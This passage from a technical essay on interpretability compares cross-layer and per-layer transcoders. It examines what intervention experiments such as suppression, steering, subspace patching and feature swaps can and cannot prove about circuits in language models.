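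Lange welcomed the suggestion but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The commenter cared about the difference in method only if it led to wrong predictions about the model's behavior. Another commenter pointed out that a one-layer network could do the whole task, and Lange answered that such a network would still misrepresent a model that uses two steps.

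Lange's stricter standard seems right for intervention experiments, because a one-layer copy could match the model on every possible input and still wrongly predict the effect of removing e partway through.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same problem in real models, where nobody knows the correct circuit. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 with matching settings. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

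They also drew graphs for a set of prompts on Gemma-2 and added up each layer's direct positive contributions to the most likely next token. The total grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used the CLT.

We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps, but also if CLTs work as intended. Representing a concept only once, at the layer where it first appears, moves features and contributions toward the early layers even if no step is missing. The Gemma-2 comparison also used transcoders from two different sources, so some of the difference may come from their training.

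The most specific evidence comes from the MIT license, a widely copied software license that Gemma-2 has memorized. The model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for saying forms of "sell" combine with features for present-tense verbs. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and mostly connects the answer to features in the first two layers. A researcher would conclude from the per-layer graph that the model combines general grammar with some memorization, but from the CLT graph that it only recalls memorized text.

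Lange and colleagues checked that the verb features aren't specific to the license. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions for verb forms in general, especially since −0.7 is a small factor for a steering experiment. It doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be correct about the memorization, and that some of the steps in the per-layer graph could be artifacts of the transcoders.

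### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible skipped step in their own graphs. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces all of these features with features in layer 1.

Merging these features is an improvement if the model is only repeating "Copenhagen" to keep it strong enough to read. But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

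To test this, a researcher could remove the Denmark direction partway through the model, let the later MLPs respond, and measure the Copenhagen direction in later layers. If the exchange is real, the Copenhagen direction should weaken too. The CLT has no later Copenhagen features to measure, so the researcher would have to use the per-layer encoders for at least the measurement.

### What cross-layer transcoders do better

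The merging that can hide a step also prevents a common problem with per-layer graphs. If a transcoder misses one feature in a long chain, the researcher can't trace the path any further back. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". If a transcoder had a 90% chance of capturing each link, it would capture all of a seven-link chain only 48% of the time, compared with 81% for a two-link chain.

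Merging features across layers is also sometimes more accurate than drawing separate features at every layer. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a hypothetical model in which two consecutive MLPs jointly combine two concepts into a third, and all three concepts then stay in the residual stream. Drawing separate features at every layer would take 13 features for these three concepts and make one shared step look like several.

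The direct measurements don't favor either design much. As described earlier, the two kinds of transcoder responded to perturbations about equally faithfully in the 18-layer model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, a 2026 study of image models, also found that the two behaved similarly when they replaced a model's MLPs. Performance stayed close to the original model's when they replaced only the MLPs in late layers, and got worse when they replaced all of them. That comparison measures outputs, so it can't detect whether a transcoder skips a step in the original model's computation.

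Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a mechanism, as Olah's example shows. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model. They cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show lookup-table features instead.

The suppression experiments on 36 + 59 leave open whether the model itself uses a lookup table, because a trigonometric method can also track the last digit separately from the approximate size.

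### Testing for a skipped step

Suppose a CLT graph shows A acting directly on C, but the researcher suspects that in the model A acts on C through B. This suspicion might come from a per-layer graph, from active neurons in a layer where the CLT has no active features, or from knowledge of the task. Suppressing A can't distinguish these two mechanisms, because C should fall either way. The researcher needs to change B independently of A.

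| Intervention in the original model | If A acts directly on C | If A acts through B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress A | C falls | C falls |
| Suppress B and leave A unchanged | C stays the same | C falls |
| Suppress A and hold B at its original value | C falls | C stays the same |

The last row is needed because B might affect C without being part of A's route. If suppressing B lowers C, and suppressing A while holding B constant also lowers C, the model probably uses both B and a route from A to C that bypasses B. The size of each drop then shows how much the graph left out.

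Several details can make a skipped step look like a direct effect:

- **The clamped layers.** The intervention has to end before the MLP that reads B, so that this MLP can respond.
- **Incomplete removal.** The researcher should check how much of B remains after the suppression.
- **Redundant features.** *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating single CLT features had no effect for most features. On average, only about 185 features had a nonzero effect in Gemma-2 and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. The researcher should therefore suppress all the features for B together.

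A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and take an amplification for a separate reasoning step. If B is only a stronger copy of A, suppressing B will still weaken C, even though the CLT has left out only the amplification. Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions that the two layers write, and they regard nearly perpendicular directions as unambiguous evidence of separate steps. That seems too strong, because the later layer might write in a new direction while still reading A directly. The comparison can distinguish a new concept from an amplified one, but the researcher still needs the intervention to show that the later layer depends on B.

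### Training for faithfulness

Instead of looking for these mistakes afterwards, researchers could try to prevent them during training. Olah tried adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which is 6 for the two matrices above. Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of compute for a real model, so Olah estimated the penalty by comparing how the two respond to random directions. The penalty removed the memorized feature in his toy model, but some of the other features were still slightly wrong.

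A transcoder can partly get around this penalty by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which gives it the right slopes with little loss of sparsity. Olah also doesn't think a perfect match is desirable. If a concept is spread over 10 neurons that also help to represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one large response for the concept and nine small ones that a readable transcoder should probably leave out. He presents all of this as preliminary.

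For CLTs, Lange and colleagues propose penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's individual decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers is penalized four times as much as writing to one. They hadn't tested it when they published the post. A commenter who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers, and found the training harder to tune. This is an informal report of one attempt that didn't measure faithfulness directly.

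They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400. This limit would prevent the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

Training on broader measures of quality hasn't worked well so far. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *CLT-Forge* reports that optimizing the replacement score directly gave unstable and noisy results. Even a better replacement score wouldn't show that the original model uses the same steps as the replacement model.

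*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the Jacobian to evaluate existing transcoders instead of training new ones. It compares six transcoders for Gemma-3 models with simplified MLPs that keep only some of the original neurons. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians had a cosine similarity to the original MLP's Jacobian that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the simplified MLPs' Jacobians had. Nearly all of the transcoders' similarity came from features that closely resembled single neurons, and the remaining features accounted for only about 0.1.

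This suggests that neurons may be a better basis for some late-layer graphs, even if they are harder to label. But a Jacobian describes only the response to very small changes, so researchers would still need to test how well such graphs predict the effects of ablation and strong steering.

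## What a successful intervention proves about a circuit

In the XOR example, the cross-layer transcoder's graph left out half of the real circuit but still passed an intervention test, because the graph and the real circuit both implied the same drop. A successful intervention supports a claim only to the extent that it rules out other explanations, and a stronger claim requires ruling out more of them.

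Suppose a graph shows features A promoting features B, which promote the answer. Researchers might make any of six claims based on experiments on this path. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Result that supports it | Rival explanation that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Changing A alters the output | The change has a larger effect than random changes of the same size | The model can respond to A but doesn't use it on this prompt |
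| A plays this part on this prompt | Removing A's normal contribution, and no more, moves the answer as predicted | A affects the answer by a route missing from the graph |
| The effect runs through B | The effect disappears when the researcher holds B at its original value | Holding B fixed also blocks another step that overlaps with it |
| The labels are right | Swapping in related concepts changes the answers to several different questions as the labels imply | A narrower or broader concept fits the same results |
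| This path is the main mechanism | The answer loses most of its lead without the path and keeps most of it with the path alone | Another path does the same work when this one is missing |
| The circuit operates on other prompts | The same interventions, fixed in advance, succeed on new prompts | The new prompts are too similar to the original |

Many interventions directly support only the claim in the first row. Random controls can rule out general disruption, but a direction can have a specific effect on the output even if the model doesn't use it on the prompt. To show that the model uses A, the researcher has to remove A's normal contribution. A steering factor of 0 does this, while a factor of −5 also adds a strong push that the model never produced.

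Showing that A's effect runs through B requires a run that changes A while holding B fixed. Effects guaranteed by the choice of end layer don't count as evidence.

### What an intervention says about a label

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a two-part test for whether part of a model represents a concept. The part has to become active when the concept appears in the input, and changing the part has to change the concept's role in the output. A steering experiment tests only the second condition.

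In a replication of some of Anthropic's earlier feature experiments on the open model Llama 3.1, basic steering worked, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. These features came from sparse autoencoders, so the exact results may not apply to transcoders. Transcoder features with similar themes are probably also hard to tell apart, because researchers name them in much the same way as sparse autoencoder features.

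Ameisen and colleagues found that a label can fit one prompt and still be too general. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also tended to be less general in larger transcoders. A researcher who found one of these features on a single prompt would reasonably call it "say during", and suppressing it might well make "during" less likely. But suppressing a feature for saying "during" in only one kind of sentence would have the same effect on that prompt.

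### Necessary and sufficient

A path is necessary if the model can't give the answer without it, and sufficient if the model can give the answer with that path alone. Suppose the path through Texas adds 4 to Austin's logit, the shortcut from Dallas adds another 4, and the best rival city has a logit of 3.

| Paths left working | Austin | Best rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 3 | Austin |
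| Texas only | 4 | 3 | Austin |
| Shortcut only | 4 | 3 | Austin |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | The rival |

Either path alone is enough to produce the answer Austin, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removed the Texas path and looked only at the answer would conclude that the path did nothing, although it supplies half of Austin's support. Another researcher who removed the shortcut and saw that the model still answers Austin might wrongly conclude that the Texas path is the whole explanation. Measuring Austin's logit would help avoid both mistakes, because it falls from 8 to 4 when either path is removed.

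Ameisen and colleagues call necessity "somewhat restrictive" because they often see several mechanisms contributing in parallel. That seems right, and it means that calling one path the main mechanism is a claim about how much it contributes relative to the others. A researcher can't support that claim just by showing that the path has an effect.

A step can also be necessary without being interesting. In the addition prompts, features that recognize a math problem are necessary, but they don't explain how the model gets 95. Ameisen and colleagues often leave such features out of their simplified diagrams, which is why they choose not to measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. So a published diagram of a few supernodes shows a selection of noteworthy steps, and no one has shown that those steps can produce the answer by themselves.

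### Producing the predicted word

If a researcher injects California features and the model answers "Sacramento", those features were enough to produce that answer, together with everything else active on the prompt. This doesn't show that the model normally names capitals that way, because an injection can work through a pathway that the model has but doesn't otherwise use.

For example, the fact-editing method ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that a model gives a new answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Earlier work found that these edits can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this by showing that an edit can open a new route through the layer.

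They approximated each edit by changing the layer's neurons along a single direction, then removed the part of that direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. If that part were irrelevant, the edit should have worked as before. But the score for adopting the new answer, where 1 means complete confidence in it, fell below 0.001. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

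To show that the model normally uses some features to produce a word, researchers should find those features active in the unmodified run and show that removing their normal contribution makes the word less likely. In the poem about the carrot, the "rabbit" features were active at the newline before anyone intervened, and suppressing them changed the line. This is better evidence that the model normally plans than getting it to end a line with "green".

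### The dormant-route argument

The fact-editing result is one case of a more general objection by Makelov and colleagues. They studied subspace patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy the part of an activation along a chosen direction from one run into the other, leaving the rest unchanged. The output can change as expected even if that direction doesn't carry the relevant information.

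Their toy network shows how this can go wrong. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$. The first value is disconnected because it isn't used to compute the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

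Now copy information from a run with $x' = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$:

| Direction copied | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first and second values, in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In general, the patch in the last row gives

$$h = \left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

The first value differs between the two runs, and the patch turns that difference into activity in the second value. The patch produces exactly the right output, even though the network's normal computation uses neither value.

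Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, one of two named people gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. They trained one direction in the neuron activations of an MLP layer, and another in the residual stream, so that patching either would have the same effect as reversing the order of the first two names. The table shows the average percentage of the correct name's lead over the other name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the other name came out ahead on average.

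| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that three attention heads known to matter for this task do not respond to that part. Without its disconnected part, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in every row, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. An effective direction can be found even after the MLP's weights are replaced with random ones, so its existence is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

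Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks actually distribute information across neurons. Their strongest objection is that the direction both sides accept as correct also fails the test. In the toy network, removing the disconnected part of the third value's direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

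We get that figure only if we don't rescale the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test doesn't show that it is misleading. Wu and colleagues are right that the toy example doesn't justify the test.

They also point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component still matters if patching it shifts half of one name's lead over the other.

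Alternatively, the layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel, in which case copying the whole layer would have little effect. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their view, since random weights contain no learned signals.

**How training inflates an effect.** Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part moves the output three times as far as the whole does, the rest must move it back by twice the whole's effect. They measured a threefold effect for a trained direction in a small Qwen model judging movie reviews. Such excesses came largely from training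 objectives that reward a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match a target effect.

Transcoder features are fixed in advance, which avoids much of the problem of choosing directions with inflated intervention effects. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs without using intervention results, so training doesn't favor such directions. Its decoder vectors also write to the MLP's output rather than its neurons, so the MLP's output weights can't remove any part of them.

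A transcoder feature's contribution may still be absent from the MLP's actual output, if other features or the reconstruction error cancel it. To check, a researcher can compare the original MLPs' outputs on the Dallas and Oakland prompts along the decoder vectors of the Texas and California features. If the outputs hardly differ along those vectors, the swap is adding something that the MLPs don't normally output.

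Choosing the strength and layers that give the largest effect also reintroduces the selection for large effects that training avoided, and a strong injection can activate dormant units in later layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every trained direction with a copy of the whole activation, and the same comparison would be useful here. A researcher could copy the whole residual stream at "Oakland" into the Dallas prompt at the same layer. If the feature swap shifts the output toward Sacramento much more than this copy does, the excess is not good evidence of how the model handles Oakland.

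### Different circuits can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation standing. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One of these had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to do this:

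$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a)$$

Researchers tested two candidate algorithms by changing the neurons that supposedly held each algorithm's intermediate results. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each could be matched to several different sets of neurons. When the researchers instead looked for subnetworks first and then interpreted them, they found many that reproduced the XOR results without error, and several valid interpretations of each.

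Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts the network's behavior or lets people control it. This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but it limits what a successful intervention can prove. If two circuits predict the same results for every intervention tried so far, the experiments support only what the circuits have in common.

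The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to tell its circuits apart. A language model allows many more tests, but it also has far more possible circuits.

This argument applies fully to transcoder features. A transcoder produces one graph for a prompt, but another transcoder trained on the same model can produce a different one, as with the Copenhagen prompt. Fixing the features before the experiment doesn't tell us which graph is right. It would help to draw graphs with several separately trained transcoders and choose an intervention for which the graphs predict different results.

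### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Many intervention tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if a map links the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, so that changing a variable has the same result as changing the matching activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like.

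Suppose an activation still contains enough information to identify the input. A powerful map could then recover the input, calculate whatever intermediate result the algorithm needs, and produce a new activation that leads to the required output. The map itself would be performing the algorithm's computation, so we would learn nothing about the network from the test.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, based on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues accept that causal abstraction needs some assumption about how models encode information, but argue that the theory doesn't supply one, which leaves no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Even a linear map may perform some of the computation credited to the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Sutter and colleagues' finding that linear maps sometimes score higher than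 the network's own accuracy.

The proof hardly applies to features fixed in advance, because each feature reads one direction and applies a threshold, and nobody trains the transcoder to match the algorithm in the graph. But researchers still choose which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token position, and there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six features from a hundred. A researcher who chose the groups after seeing the effects could fit many different explanations to the same model. Fixing the groups first removes this freedom, but the test still relies on the assumption that the model stores the relevant concepts as directions.

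### How far the Dallas evidence reaches

Lindsey and colleagues claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on the Dallas prompt, and that this "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning".

The experiments show that the chosen features affect the output, because suppressing different groups led to different, sensible mistakes. There is also good evidence that the Texas features contribute to the answer on this prompt. They were active without any intervention, and suppressing them reduced the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%.

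Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this kind of validation that apply here. Changing a whole group of features at once supports a role for the Texas group but not for each feature in it. Checking mainly the direction of effects can't confirm how much each path contributes, and choosing the layer with the largest effect can exaggerate a path's importance.

Two kinds of experiment give fairly strong evidence that the effect runs through the Texas features. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened both the Texas features and the answer "Austin", and replacing the Texas features with California features produced "Sacramento". A more direct test would suppress "Dallas" while holding the Texas features at their original values. If the path in the graph is right, this should reverse most of the drop in "Austin", except for the part that came through the shortcut.

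The swaps also support the label, since the model gave the capital of each injected place. But every prompt asked for a capital, so the features might represent something narrower than the state, such as information useful for naming its capital. Asking for the largest city or the governor of the state containing Dallas would test this. If the features represent the state, the same Texas-to-California swap should produce Los Angeles or California's governor.

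The experiments don't establish that the two-step path is the main mechanism. Multiplying the Texas features by −2 subtracted three times their normal contribution and lowered Austin's log-odds by about 6.6. If the effect was proportional to the amount subtracted, subtracting the contribution once would lower the log-odds by 2.2 and leave Austin's probability at about 84%. The effect may not have been proportional, but this shows how the model could use a Texas step that isn't necessary for its answer.

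Evidence from other prompts is more limited. The Oakland graph has the same structure, and swaps with several other places worked, but all of these prompts use the same sentence. In the much smaller Gemma-2 model, most of Birardi and Paulo's capital swaps failed when they changed only the state features. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as existence proofs and call them a biased sample that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas result is therefore good evidence that the model used a Texas step to answer this question, but not evidence of how often it answers two-step questions this way.
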